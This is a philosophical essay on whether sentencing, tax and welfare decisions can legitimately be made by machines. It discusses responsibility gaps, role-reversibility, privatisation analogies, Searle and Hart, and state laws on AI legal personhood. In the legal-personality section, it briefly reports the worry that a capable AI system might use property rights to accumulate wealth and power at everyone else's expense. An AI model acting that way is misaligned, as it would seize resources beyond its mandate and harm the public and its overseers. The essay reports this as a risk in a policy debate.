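Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology has created a responsibility gap. He disagrees with pessimists, who want to restrict AI because of the supposed gap, and optimists, who hope to bridge it. He thinks moral responsibility is flexible enough to accommodate the new machines. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026), a paper on governing groups of people and AI agents, credits him with developing a corrective, forward-looking kind of responsibility. Someone who did not cause a wrongful refusal can still have the job of putting it right and preventing another. This answers many practical complaints,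 but not Sparrow's, since nobody can put right the soldiers' deaths.

The philosopher Peter Königs, another critic, asks those who worry about responsibility gaps to say exactly when the gaps occur and why they matter. He thinks any that do occur need not trouble us much. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* goes further and argues that some gaps are welcome. This is most plausible when every option is terrible and the choice would burden whoever made it. It is much less plausible for a prison sentence, because the prisoner's strong claim to an explanation outweighs the judge's peace of mind.

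Sometimes the problem is that too many people are responsible. Bonderud discusses a Tesla in self-driving mode that killed a motorcyclist in April 2024. Police arrested the driver, who admitted to looking at a phone, but one could also blame the company for its software or the regulator for its testing. Guy Pearce, a consultant whom Bonderud interviewed, warns that shared accountability often leaves no one accountable. If each party can blame another, the remedy is to settle beforehand who must answer for what, which does not require a person to make each decision.

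The critics therefore weaken the claim that nobody can answer for a machine's decision. Someone can usually answer for the choice to use the machine, and a law can specify who. Anyone who still objects to letting the machine decide has to defend the stronger claim that the person who answers for a decision must also make it.

### The non-delegable core

*Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) argues that a state cannot legitimately delegate some decisions to algorithms, however capable the algorithms become. This "non-delegable core" consists of decisions that determine fundamental rights, exercise coercive power, have irreversible consequences, or require moral judgement in context that nobody can fully specify in advance.

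For these decisions, a human must be "constitutively present in the act of deciding", or a gate, in Baum and Laux's terms. Supervising from a distance or reviewing the outputs afterwards is not enough.

The four criteria are very broad if meeting any one is enough. A prison sentence plausibly meets them all, but even a routine tax assessment exercises coercive power, because the state can enforce it. Engin and colleagues leave the exact boundary in fields such as welfare and immigration to later work.

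They argue that accountability requires an agent who bears responsibility and whom others can sanction, remove or overrule, so it is not enough for a machine to keep logs and pass audits. They leave open whether people decide better than machines. This distinguishes their position from Weizenbaum's, which they read as resting on computers' lack of compassion and wisdom.

Engin and colleagues also describe an "accountability-capability paradox", in which the better a system performs, the less an official can meaningfully second-guess it. The pressure to defer therefore grows, and an official who defers has in effect delegated the decision. They say this is already happening in bail, immigration, welfare and child protection, and cite Australia's Robodebt scheme, which progressively removed human review of automated debt notices. Sparrow foresaw similar pressure in war, where combat may become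 too fast for a person to approve each strike. Engin and colleagues argue that only institutions designed to keep people present, not further technical progress, can resolve the paradox.

The paradox is a plausible prediction, but it also casts doubt on the remedy. A law can make an official sign every decision, but if the official always follows the machine, the signature only changes who gets the blame. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, agree that humans, unlike machines, can bear moral responsibility, but add that people placed in the process may not understand the system, may be unable to monitor every step, or may be too slow to intervene. By Matthias's standard, blaming such a person would be unjust. Having an official in the process therefore secures accountability only if the official also has the time,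 information and authority to decide otherwise.

Deference is not always a failure of responsibility. A doctor who relies on an accurate blood test is still responsible for the treatment. This deference is responsible if the doctor had good reason to trust the test and would have noticed a result that made no sense for the patient.

### Three objections and the replies

One objection is that people already make the decision when they write the rules that the machine follows. Engin and colleagues reply that decisions in the core are those for which no rules written beforehand are adequate, so the people who wrote the rules have not decided the unforeseen case. Their reply is convincing for contextual moral judgement, where it follows Hart's point about the toy car, but not for the other criteria. A fixed fine for filing a tax return late is coercive, but a legislature can specify it completely,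 and it is then natural to say that the legislators decided what late filers must pay.

Engin and colleagues object to having a second AI system review the first, because this lengthens the chain of authorisation without ending it in a human decision-maker. They are right that if one machine cannot bear responsibility, adding another does not help. But the reviewing system could refer doubtful cases to a named official who is responsible for both systems. The chain would then end in a human, even though no human took part in most of the decisions.

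Engin and colleagues consider the strongest objection to be that well-designed systems can be more consistent than human bureaucracies, and easier to inspect and contest. They accept that these gains are real but reply that the gains improve what a system does without settling who answers for it. The distinction is sound, since a perfectly documented decision may still have nobody accountable for it. But it does not follow that having someone to answer is always worth accepting more mistakes. Engin and colleagues themselves say that a state fails the public if it declines to use a system that would materially improve outcomes. A family that depends on a benefit might reasonably prefer a lower risk of wrongful refusal to having an official to blame for it.

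### A human or an institution?

The replies all rely on the premise that accountability must end in a human being. Engin and colleagues write that accountability requires "a human agent or institution" to bear responsibility. In the next sentence, they say that the agent must be human, because authorisation is "structurally a human relationship". They support this premise with citations, including one to Hart's *The Concept of Law*, and later repeat it with the same reference to Hart, but they never argue for it.

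The premise needs an argument, because institutions seem able to meet the conditions that Engin and colleagues set. Courts overrule government agencies, legislatures can abolish them, and the law already treats companies as persons for many purposes. If a tax office can be accountable for what its staff do, perhaps it can be accountable for what its software does. Once an office also acts through software, the reply that institutions act only through people is itself in dispute.

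Hart's book gives this view limited support. In Hart's theory, a legal system rests on its officials' shared acceptance of certain rules about what counts as law. The system as a whole therefore depends on people, but officials could accept a rule that gives legal force to a computer's output, as German officials do with automated tax assessments. Engin and colleagues argue that authority must be justified *to* human beings because only a rights-bearing subject can be wronged when authority is misused. This argument concerns the people a decision affects and doesn't settle who or what may make it.

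Even if accountability must end in a human being, it does not follow that this person must be present at each decision. Engin and colleagues illustrate traditional accountability with a minister who is personally responsible for every decision made under the minister's authority, and whom parliament can remove. Ministers never see most of those decisions. Engin and colleagues also relax their own requirement for harms that build up over millions of small decisions, such as platforms' decisions about which posts to remove. For these harms, they require only continuous monitoring by an institution with the power to correct the pattern. If monitoring can secure accountability for an effect on a whole democracy, it is not clear why a person must be present when a single welfare claim is decided.

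Sparrow's point about respect still holds despite these criticisms. When a state imprisons someone, that person can fairly demand that somebody with real control over the process explain the decision and take the blame if it was wrong. A judge who decides each case can meet this demand, but a minister who approved the sentencing software, understood its error rate and could withdraw it might meet it too. Anyone who still wants a judge, even if the minister takes full responsibility for every sentence, must have some further reason.

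## The view that some decisions bind only when made by a person

One possible reason to require a human judge is that a criminal sentence has authority only if a person passes it. On this view, a decision's legitimacy depends partly on who makes it, so a machine could not adequately replace the judge even if it reached exactly the same result. Elections work this way. If a pollster could predict every vote perfectly, a country could skip the vote and install the candidate who would have won, but nobody would have elected that president. Defenders of the view have to show that sentencing is like voting in this respect, and that a legitimate sentence has to come from a human being.

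### Contracting out punishment

Lawyers and philosophers had a similar dispute about whether governments may hand public functions to private companies. Critics of private prisons usually object to the results, such as poor treatment of inmates. Volokh (2026) points out in *What's (Fundamentally) Wrong with Privatization?* that a better contract or closer monitoring could fix such problems. Some critics have therefore looked for an objection that would apply even if a private prison were as good as a public one, or better.

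Dorfman and Harel (2012), in *The Case Against Privatization*, argue that a company's guards can imprison someone as the state ordered, but that the state has not then carried out its own order. They think punishment is justified because it expresses the state's condemnation of the crime, which a private company's act cannot do. Suppose a neighbour hears that a court has sentenced someone to thirty days and locks the offender in a cellar for that long. The offender serves the right term, but the state has not punished anyone. Unlike the neighbour, the company acts at the state's request, so the argument works only if that request does not make the company's act the state's own.

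Israel's Supreme Court reached a similar conclusion in 2009 when it struck down a law on private prisons. According to Medina's *Constitutional Limits to Privatization*, all eight justices in the majority accepted that prisoners have a right not to be coerced by employees of a for-profit company. The court held that the company's economic motives were enough to violate human rights, even if it treated inmates exactly as a public prison would. Volokh objects that this compares an idealised public service with a caricature of business, because some state guards care only about their pay, and former prison officials who care about doing the job well might run a private prison. This is a good objection to the court's reasoning about motives, but it is weaker against Dorfman and Harel because their claim is about whose act the punishment is.

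In the United States, the Federal Activities Inventory Reform Act of 1998 defines an "inherently governmental" function as one so closely related to the public interest that federal employees must perform it. It is hard to tell from this definition which functions qualify, and the boundary has moved. Federal purchasing rules count tax collection as inherently governmental unless a statute provides otherwise. In 2004 Congress let private firms collect some overdue taxes. The tax service stopped using them in 2009, and Congress ordered it to start again in 2015. American courts have mostly avoided deciding whether running a prison is inherently governmental. Volokh notes that they give inmates of private prisons the same constitutional rights as other inmates, and otherwise pay little attention to who runs the prison.

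A function that moves on and off a list in this way is unlikely to be governmental by its nature. But Dorfman and Harel could reply that Congress was wrong about some functions, because their argument does not depend on what any legislature has decided.

The argument of *Reclaiming the Public* (2024) is also hard to apply to machines, because it distinguishes public from private rather than human from machine. In Volokh's summary, officials speak in our name only if their decisions reflect our perspectives and are attributable to us, conditions that a truly public institution can meet but no individual can. A justice ministry that wrote and ran its own sentencing software might therefore qualify, at least if its use of the software counts as the ministry's own act. The argument is more of a problem for software that a company sells to the courts, such as COMPAS, an American program owned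 by Equivant that scores how likely offenders are to reoffend.

The 2012 argument does not seem to apply to an ordinary tax assessment, since it condemns nobody. But Dorfman and Harel (2015) argue in *Against Privatization as Such* that the combined privatisation of services, including tax inquiry offices, weakens citizens' shared responsibility for public life. This objection is to a general trend and does not make any particular tax bill less binding.

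### Judges who could stand trial

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, expect the argument that humans catch errors machines miss to weaken as technology improves. They therefore defend keeping human judges on grounds of democratic equality rather than accuracy. In a democracy, they argue, people who make decisions should themselves be open to the effects of such decisions, and should always be able, in some meaningful sense, to swap places with the people they judge. They call this role-reversibility.

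The main example is the criminal jury. A juror who convicts someone of theft is bound by the same law and could one day be the defendant. This encourages jurors to judge as they would want to be judged. It also makes the verdict a form of self-rule, because jurors are subject to the law they apply.

This view excludes machines because it requires whoever makes a decision to be vulnerable to the same kind of decision. A program cannot serve a prison sentence, and switching it off for five years would not take from it what prison takes from a person, such as time with their children. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson therefore suggest that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when robots also appear as defendants.

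One objection is that judges face little risk of the penalties they impose, since a well-paid judge with a clean record is unlikely to go to prison for burglary. How much this matters depends on why role-reversibility is valuable. If its purpose is to make judges humble, such a small risk may not have much effect, and a carefully trained machine might be less harsh than a judge who can't imagine being poor. The stronger argument is that role-reversibility expresses the equality of judge and defendant under the law. A remote possibility is enough for that, because a judge who did commit burglary would face the same court.

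But even equality doesn't always require reversible roles. An immigration judge who is a citizen cannot be deported, yet decides whether others will be. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could call this a democratic defect in immigration law, and some people would agree. But anyone who thinks a citizen can legitimately decide these cases has to accept that role-reversibility is not always necessary.

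Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, argues that role-reversibility serves further ends, which AI judges might achieve in another way. For example, one reason to put judges under the law they apply is to stop them from favouring people like themselves. A machine with no interests of its own might not need this safeguard. This reply works against arguments based on the benefits of role-reversibility, but not against the claim that being judged by an equal is itself part of democratic equality.

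Role-reversibility seems too strong a requirement if applied literally. It would also rule out automated tax assessments, because tax software pays no tax. But the legislators who set the rates have to pay them, and once the rates are set, little is left to decide about an employee with one job. Role-reversibility more plausibly matters for whoever makes the choices on which people could reasonably disagree. Legislators make most of those choices in a simple tax case, but they often leave a judge to choose between, say, two years in prison and four.

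### Reciprocity under the rule of law

Tasioulas's *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* begins with what he calls congruence, one requirement of the rule of law, which is that officials actually apply the law that has been announced. Machines seem well suited to meet this requirement. Human judges are often inconsistent. In one study of randomly allocated American asylum cases, one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%. A program with fixed code would at least give identical cases the same answer.

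However, Tasioulas argues that congruence matters mainly because it respects people's rational autonomy, which is their ability to step back from their inclinations, weigh reasons and act on their conclusions. People can use the law to make plans only if officials follow it. He asks whether a decision-maker without rational autonomy can fully respect it in others.

Tasioulas illustrates the problem with two kinds of doctor in Plato's *Laws*. The slave doctor prescribes by trial and error and explains nothing, while the free doctor investigates the illness, talks to the patient and waits for consent. Both might prescribe the same medicine, but only the free doctor makes the patient a partner in the cure. The slave doctor is also human, so the example shows that having a person decide is not enough. Tasioulas also has to show that a machine could not be like the free doctor.

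Tasioulas gives three reasons. The first is that defendants should receive legal reasons for a decision, and those reasons should be the ones that led to it. One image-recognition program learned to tell wolves from huskies by looking for snow, so it was often right, but for a bad reason. A legal program might have a similar fault, and a second program could then write a persuasive judgment for a decision it had no part in making. This is a serious worry about some systems, but not all. He allows that older software with rules written in ordinary language might avoid the problem. Simple tax software does avoid it, because the software uses the rates set by law for that very reason, and the employee can check the sum.

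His second reason is answerability. He accepts that the people who design and adopt a system are responsible for it, but thinks their responsibility is more diffuse than that of a judge who decides a case and stands behind the decision. The minister who approves sentencing software answers to everyone it affects as a group, whereas the judge answers to the defendant in the courtroom. He adds that litigants can value having a judge answer to them even when they think the judge got the case wrong.

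The third reason is reciprocity. Citizens use the law to guide their conduct, and judges commit themselves to deciding by the same law. In a trial, the defendant can argue about what the law requires, and the judge can show in the reasons for the decision that the court considered the argument. Each treats the other as someone who can understand and act on reasons. Tasioulas excludes machines because he thinks they cannot stand back and ask whether they ought to follow the law at all, and so cannot commit themselves to anything. He applies this to current AI and to the more general systems that researchers anticipate, but this claim about what machines are like could turn out to be false. Some systems already refuse requests on ethical grounds, which looks a little like standing back, though it may not amount to a commitment.

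The argument applies well to a prison sentence, where there is much to argue about and the defendant has much to lose. It has little force in the simple tax case, where the law leaves almost nothing to discuss. In a lecture, *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Tasioulas (2023) suggests that a right to a human decision would apply most strongly to complex decisions on which reasonable people could differ and which seriously affect someone's interests or rights. He thinks automated traffic lights may be too trivial for the right to apply. The right could require the state to let people opt out of automation, offer them an appeal to a human, or ban automation entirely. For the employee who disputes a tax bill, an appeal would seem enough.

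Mercy is a harder case for machines. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) argue in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* that a humane legal system needs mercy and that nobody could automate it even in principle. Tasioulas makes a narrower claim. He notes that sentencing guidelines can make repentance a ground for leniency, and allows that a machine might produce suitably merciful sentences. But he thinks it could not express the sympathy of someone who might have ended up in the same position. The prisoner would go home on the same day in either case, so the loss is in what the leniency means. Some prisoners might care about that a great deal, but others would be content with the earlier release.

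### Bearing the weight of a decision

Susienka argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* that when someone already has duties to the person affected, as a doctor does to a patient or a judge to a defendant, a correct decision does not fulfil all of them. A judge also owes the defendant recognition respect, the respect due to anyone as a moral agent. In her view, this requires the judge to "bear the moral weight", which means endorsing the judgment as their own while understanding what it will do to the defendant's life. A judge who merely reads out a computer's sentence does not do this, even if the sentence is right.

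Susienka thinks a machine cannot bear this weight either, because it has no self-awareness and does not share human vulnerability. She adds that statistical systems judge people by what is true of others like them, and that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability. The last claim is too strong, because doctors rightly choose treatments by how often they have worked for similar patients, and a system could process every page of a defendant's file. Her argument is better without this claim, since even a machine that processed every detail of the case might not recognise the defendant in the way she describes.

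Susienka also argues that outsourcing such decisions degrades the people who should have made them. Judges who must apply the law to real defendants keep asking whether the law is just. If citizens leave more of these decisions to machines, they may stop thinking of themselves as responsible for their society. This is partly a prediction, and she gives no measurements to support it. The argument also gives judges and citizens a reason to keep making these decisions themselves, whatever the defendant wants.

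However, Susienka accepts that some defendants might prefer a machine, for instance if they come from a group that human judges have treated unfairly, and she would not rule out letting them have one. If a defendant can waive the human judge, a sentence passed by a machine can presumably bind. Her argument therefore supports a right to ask for a human judge more than the view that only a human can pass a valid sentence.

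The argument does not easily extend to the tax assessment. Susienka limits it to high-stakes decisions and suggests that these are likely to concern liberty, health and relationships. An employee's ordinary tax bill involves none of these, and automating it would not end any relationship between the employee and a tax official.

Sonali Chakravarti, who studies juries at Wesleyan University, makes a related argument about doubt using the 2026 film *Mercy*, in which an AI judge gives a defendant a guilt score of 97.5% and will execute him unless he brings it down to 92%. Chakravarti thinks this misrepresents what jurors do. An AI tool measures how much uncertainty there is, but jurors also have to ask what kind it is, because some doubts may call for more discussion and others may show that the evidence is too weak to convict.

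Chakravarti draws on the legal historian James Q. Whitman, who traces the reasonable doubt standard to medieval Christians who feared making judgments that belonged to God. On this account, the standard acknowledges jurors' hesitation about punishing as well as their uncertainty about the facts. Chakravarti concludes that a machine cannot do a juror's work, because it cannot take responsibility for inflicting punishment or feel how grave a mistake would be. She considers human deliberation necessary for the moral legitimacy of criminal justice.

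A machine could probably learn to distinguish weak evidence from unfinished discussion, so Chakravarti's argument rests mainly on the claim that jurors take responsibility. But Whitman suggests that unanimity comforts jurors by letting the twelve share that responsibility, while Susienka worries about responsibility spread so widely that people don't notice they have it. If both are right, sharing responsibility is acceptable up to a point, but neither says where that point is.

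Chakravarti's argument also applies better to the verdict than to the sentence. A judge usually chooses the prison term alone, after the verdict, and many countries convict people without a jury. So a jury cannot be necessary for legitimate punishment, though the argument may still show that some person must take responsibility for finding the defendant guilty. A simple tax assessment involves no finding of guilt, and the employee has no reason to want the tax office to agonise over it.

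### Offices that already decide impersonally

Large bureaucracies are a problem for all these arguments. Many people receive official decisions from someone they never meet, who spent a few minutes on the file and followed a manual. That official may not have borne the moral weight of the decision or considered any arguments. If such decisions are still legitimate, it is hard to see why a machine's would not be.

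Tasioulas considers a similar objection, that he compares machines with ideal judges when real judges often rationalise their decisions afterwards. He replies that a human judge at least *could* give honest reasons and take responsibility, so people can hope for this from a judge but not from a machine. The reply has some force in a courtroom, where a defendant can address the judge and sometimes change their mind. It has much less force in an office where officials have no time to read what claimants write. A claimant there might gain more from an automatic first decision and a proper hearing on appeal than from an overworked official at both stages.

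Defenders could instead condemn impersonal bureaucracy along with automation. That would be consistent, but it would cast doubt on many decisions that people accept as binding, including most tax assessments. It is more plausible that criminal trials depend on personal judgment for their authority but that routine administration never has.

### Whether sentencing needs a person

Several of these arguments show that something valuable would be lost through automation, but not that a machine's decision would not be binding. Tasioulas treats the rule of law as a separate value from legitimacy and accepts that the benefits of automation could sometimes outweigh the losses. Susienka likewise says a society might decide the loss is worth accepting. A brusque and inattentive judge may show a defendant very little respect, but the defendant must still serve the sentence unless a higher court intervenes.

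The best case for a stronger conclusion rests on Dorfman and Harel's idea that punishment condemns. A £1,000 fine and a £1,000 tax bill take the same amount of money, but only the fine expresses condemnation. Condemning someone may be like apologising, which a person has to mean. Software can draft a company's apology, but the company has not apologised until someone with the authority to apologise for it adopts the words. Likewise, a machine might suggest a prison term and draft the reasons, but a judge would have to adopt them before the community had condemned the offender. The judge would then be a gate, in Baum and Laux's sense, and clicking "approve" without reading would not be enough.

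The need for a human judge would then depend on the practice of punishment and would not be intrinsic, because a state can confine people without condemning them, as in quarantine. The requirement would also be narrower than Engin and colleagues' non-delegable core, which might extend to every use of coercive power. It would not cover tax assessments or hardship claims, although Tasioulas's criteria give some hardship claimants a good case for a human decision.

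The comparison with apologies is not conclusive. A legislature could condemn an offence in advance, fix the penalty, and leave a machine to identify who committed it. Mandatory sentences are still punishments, even though judges have no choice about the penalty. A defender of the view can reply that the judge still condemns the particular offender, whom the legislators did not know about. That reply is plausible for murder, but less so for a speeding fine that a camera triggers and a computer sends.

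Even a successful argument about what counts as punishment would not settle whether machines should send offenders to prison. According to a Jotwell review, the legal philosopher John Gardner warned that it is futile to oppose privatisation with a "conceptual stop". The same problem arises here, because a state could let machines imprison offenders and call the practice something other than punishment. Critics would then have to explain, without relying on the definition, why that practice was worse than punishment.

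Tasioulas also suggests that people may have a right to live in a society that reserves enough of its important decisions for humans, with each society largely free to choose which ones. If so, a country could keep human judges for sentencing and automate hardship claims, or perhaps do the reverse. Whether either decision needs a person would then be at least partly a matter of convention.

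## The view that these requirements are conventions

Conventionalists hold that a decision needs a human only if a rule requires one. They think societies assign liability and legitimacy much as they assign the right to issue banknotes, and could assign them to institutions or machines. Their best evidence is that legal systems already hold companies liable and give legal force to outcomes that nobody decided.

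### How a verdict comes to count

The philosopher John Searle explains such assignments with the formula "X counts as Y in context C". For example, a piece of printed paper (X) counts as a ten-pound note (Y) in Britain (C). As Tieffenbach explains it, X and Y are the same thing under two descriptions, and only the second mentions an institution. In *Human Social Reality and Language*, Searle says that the note has a "status function", a function it can perform only because people collectively accept that it does. Unlike a high wall, a line of stones marking a border keeps people out only if they recognise the border.

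When a jury's foreperson says "guilty", the spoken word (X) counts as a conviction (Y) because it comes from a sworn jury at the end of a trial (C). If someone in the public gallery shouts the same word, it has no legal effect. Conventionalists infer that, under a different rule, a computer's output could count as a conviction too.

Convention does determine the legal force of a verdict, but jurors also have to work out whether the defendant did it, and no rule can make their answer true. If a jury convicts an innocent person, the conviction has legal force even though the person is innocent. Similarly, a state can license anyone as a surgeon, but the licence won't give them skill. A legislature could give a program the authority to convict without making it any good at telling who is guilty.

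A status may not need an object. In *The Construction of Social Reality*, an exchange between Searle and the philosopher Barry Smith, Smith objects that much money has no physical X. A blip on a bank's computer disk seems to be a record of money, since nobody can buy anything with the blip itself. If Smith is right, a legal status can exist without any particular thing or act that counts as it.

### Hart on ascribing responsibility

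In a 1949 essay, *The Ascription of Responsibility and Rights*, Hart argued that sentences such as "he did it" mainly serve to ascribe responsibility rather than to describe what happened.

Duarte d'Almeida (2016), in *Geach and Ascriptivism*, reconstructs Hart's argument. Suppose we see a man's hand strike a woman and say "he hit her". We then learn that he was hammering in a nail and she got in the way. We would withdraw the remark, or at least qualify it, although his hand moved exactly as we thought. Hart concluded that the remark did more than describe the movement. It ascribed liability to the man based on the facts, and the excuse defeated that ascription.

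Hart called such concepts "defeasible", a word he borrowed from property law. A law student learns that a contract requires an offer, an acceptance and something given in exchange, but must also learn what can follow the word "unless". A contract that meets all these conditions may still fail, for example because one side lied. Hart therefore thought that no list of necessary and sufficient conditions could define a contract or a human action.

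Geach attacked this view in *Ascriptivism* (1960) and later developed the objection with conditional sentences. Someone who says "if he hit her, he owes her an apology" hasn't accused anybody. If we add that he did hit her, it follows that he owes her an apology, but this follows only if "he hit her" means the same in both places. So its meaning cannot consist in making an accusation. Other critics pointed out that Hart's example was misleading, because most reports of what people do, such as "she opened the window", have nothing to do with blame.

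Hart conceded to his critics, and Ogleznev (2019) quotes both of his retractions in *Ascriptive legal language and its origins in the speech act theory*. Hart left the essay out of his 1968 collection *Punishment and Responsibility* because he no longer thought its main contentions were defensible, and he later told an interviewer that it contained "a central mistake". Duarte d'Almeida thinks Geach's objection didn't require Hart to retract the essay, because "he hit her" might not be a plain description even if its meaning doesn't consist in an accusation. Loui (1995), in *Hart's Critics on Defeasible Concepts and Ascriptivism*, says that even the critics mostly accepted the part of the essay about defeasibility.

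Conventionalists can make their case without the essay. Even if "he hit her" describes a fact, a judge who says "he is liable for £5,000" at the end of a case creates a debt that the claimant can enforce. This argument works well for liability but less well for answerability, since a man who hit someone out of spite seems to deserve blame before any court has considered the matter.

### Companies, ships and silence

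The law assigns liability to many things that are not human. Companies own property and pay fines. In American maritime law, a claimant can sue a ship, and the court can have it seized and sold to pay the claim. In *NhRP argues Utah court must allow H.B. 249 lawsuit to proceed*, Jake Davis (2025) defines a legal person as anything with at least one legal right or duty, and notes that Utah treats pets as legal persons for the limited purpose of protecting money set aside for their care. This definition suits the Nonhuman Rights Project, the animal rights group Davis writes for, but Utah's own statute also defines legal personhood in terms of rights and obligations.

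These examples show that the liable party need not be human, but not that liability could work without humans, because a company acts through its staff and a ship's owner loses money when a court sells the ship.

The law can also separate liability from fault. An employer usually has to pay for damage that a careless employee causes at work, however carefully the employer chose and supervised them. California has passed a rule of this general kind for AI, Assembly Bill 316, which stops developers from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to Random Lengths News' *Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Bills to Protect Children Online From AI* (2025). The law removes one way for a developer to avoid paying, but it does not settle Matthias's worry that nobody could fairly take the blame for what a learning machine does.

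Permits granted by silence are better evidence still, because they have legal force although no official decided to grant them. Under section 42a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, a permit counts as granted if the authority misses its deadline for deciding and a specific law provides for this result. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026), in *Germany*, point out that such a permit doesn't depend on any expression of intent by the authority, in answer to scholars who doubt that a fully automated decision can be an administrative act without one. The law can also reverse what silence means. In France, two months of silence from an authority generally counted as a refusal until 2014, when a reform made it count as acceptance, with many exceptions.

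However, people still have a part in these permits. Legislators chose the rule, the applicant asked for the permit, and an official could have refused the application in time, which makes the official's role corrective in Baum and Laux's sense. A rule that convicted defendants whenever a court missed its deadline would be outrageous. Conventionalists can say that this is because it would be unfair, but those who think that punishment has to condemn someone would add that the rule would not produce a real conviction at all.

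### Legal personality for AI

If companies can be legal persons, perhaps AI systems can be too. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots legal status as "electronic persons", responsible for making good the damage they cause. The Commission never proposed such a law.

More recently, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein have argued that letting advanced AI systems own property and make contracts could be useful. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) explains the reasoning. When an AI agent causes harm by itself, it may be hard to prove that any person or company was negligent. But an agent with goals needs money and computing power to pursue them. If it owned these, a court could take them away, so the agent would have a reason to obey the law whether or not it was conscious. This requires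 only a few rights and duties, which need not include the right to vote or marry.

The article accepts that even limited personality has risks. Companies might use it to escape liability, and a very capable system might use property rights to accumulate wealth and power at everyone else's expense. It concludes that today's language models probably should not be legal persons, but that banning legal personhood for all future systems is premature.

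Four American states have banned legal personhood for AI: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023, Utah in 2024 and Tennessee in 2026. Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024) forbids courts and the legislature from granting legal personhood to AI, plants, weather or astronomical objects. Tennessee's law, which FastDemocracy lists as Public Chapter 781, excludes AI, software and any type of machine from the meaning of "person" in the state's code.

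Legislators have introduced similar bills in other states, and AI Frontiers counts 12 states in all since 2022. Oklahoma's House passed one by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, and PolicyRisk's *Oklahoma HB 3546* shows it on the Senate's agenda in April. In June, however, HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reported that the state had adopted almost no AI rules and that the bill's sponsor might bring back some of his ideas. An Ohio bill would go further. According to Strohacker's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025), it would stop AI systems from owning property, leading a business or bearing liability, and would make their users liable. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* page lists no committee hearing after November 2025.

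The Nonhuman Rights Project sued over Utah's law in January 2025, arguing that the legislature had taken over the courts' job of deciding who can have rights. *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, June 2026) reported that the case was still pending. It also argued that these laws and bills close the question permanently, because none of them expires or provides for scientific review. "Permanently" is too strong, since a later legislature can ordinarily repeal a statute, but without an expiry date nobody has to reconsider it.

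The bans on recognising AI systems as legal persons suggest that personhood is a convention, since a legislature would have no reason to forbid judges to do this if they could not do it. *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, an article in the California Law Review, observes that the states with such bans have also declared embryos to be people, so their legislators have extended personhood in one case and restricted it in the other.

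Some sponsors would reject this reading. Thaddeus Claggett, who sponsored Ohio's bill, says that only humans are made in God's image. On that view, the bill would merely record a fact. A legislature can decide whether a machine may own a house, but declaring AI systems "nonsentient", as the bill also does, has no effect on whether they feel anything.

Other sponsors have a more practical aim. Oklahoma's sponsor told Kiowa County Press, in *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*, that companies should not be able to shift blame for accidents onto their AI. California's approach addresses that worry more directly, because it removes the excuse without settling what legal status AI systems may later have.

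### Replacing a standard with a threshold

Interpretation seems harder to treat as a convention, because the words "exceptional hardship" have to be interpreted whoever applies them. However, a legislature can remove those words from the law.

Suppose Parliament replaces them with an income threshold. Any household with less than £200 a week left after rent, averaged over the year, pays half its council tax, and everyone else pays in full. Maria and Colin are neighbours, each with a bill of £1,500.

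Maria has £230 a week left after rent, but her boiler failed in December, the repair used up her savings, and she spends £60 a week travelling to look after her father. Under the old rule, an officer finds her hardship exceptional and takes 60% off, so she pays £600. Under the new rule she is over the threshold and pays £1,500.

Colin has only £180 a week left, but he has £40,000 in the bank and no unusual costs. Under the old rule, the officer refuses his claim and he pays £1,500. Under the new rule, he pays £750.

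The change costs Maria £900 and saves Colin £750, so the council collects £150 more from the two of them. It also no longer needs an officer to read their claims, and Colin can work out his bill before he applies. Maria's loss might have been smaller, because a stricter officer might have given her only 20% off. Someone with the same troubles who described them badly might have got no discount. With a threshold, the decision no longer depends on the officer's mood, but people also lose the chance to explain why their case is unusual.

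Parliament could add a savings limit to exclude Colin and a deduction for emergency repairs to help Maria, but new words such as "emergency" would again require some interpretation.

Software could easily apply the simple threshold, but nobody would then be deciding whether Maria's hardship was exceptional. By contrast, if Parliament made councils compensate people for wrongful refusals, the officer could still apply the same words to Maria's claim and reach the same result. So a legislature can reassign liability without changing the decision, but it can remove the need for interpretation only by changing what is decided.

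An office can sometimes make a similar change without new legislation. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer note that German authorities may bind their own discretion through internal rules and describe this as a borderline case of lawful automation. Claimants may find such a change harder to notice or object to than an amendment that Parliament has debated.

### Acceptance, sanctions and arbitrariness

If legal statuses depend on collective acceptance, a legislature cannot create them just by passing a law. If Parliament let a program convict people, but prison governors refused to hold those convicted and employers ignored their criminal records, the convictions would have little effect. Flynn's *A Realer Institutional Reality* discusses the related objection that Searle's account cannot make sense of dissenters. For instance, a tax protester who rejects the whole system still owes the tax. Conventionalists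 can answer that it is enough for most people, and above all officials, to accept the way laws are made.

Flynn also argues that institutions often depend on beliefs that justify them. If defendants accept a judge's authority because they think the judge can understand their case, a legislature that installs a program may remove their reason for accepting the sentence.

A decree that expels a minority would not be legitimate even if everyone accepted it. Searle's formula explains how people come to treat a decision as binding, but not whether they are right to do so. Conventionalists could say that a decision is legitimate if a fair procedure gave someone or something the power to make it. This view is sensible, but it makes only the choice of decision-maker conventional, and the fairness of the procedure would need another explanation.

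Another objection is that liability is useless unless the liable party can pay or be deterred. A court could declare a thermostat liable for a fire, but the victims would get nothing. Fining a company works partly because its managers fear lawsuits and angry shareholders. For a fine to deter an AI agent, the agent would have to care about losing its money or computing power, and AI Frontiers accepts that nobody yet knows when such incentives would work. A company might also give its AI agent legal personality but no money. Compulsory insurance would compensate the victims but not deter the agent.

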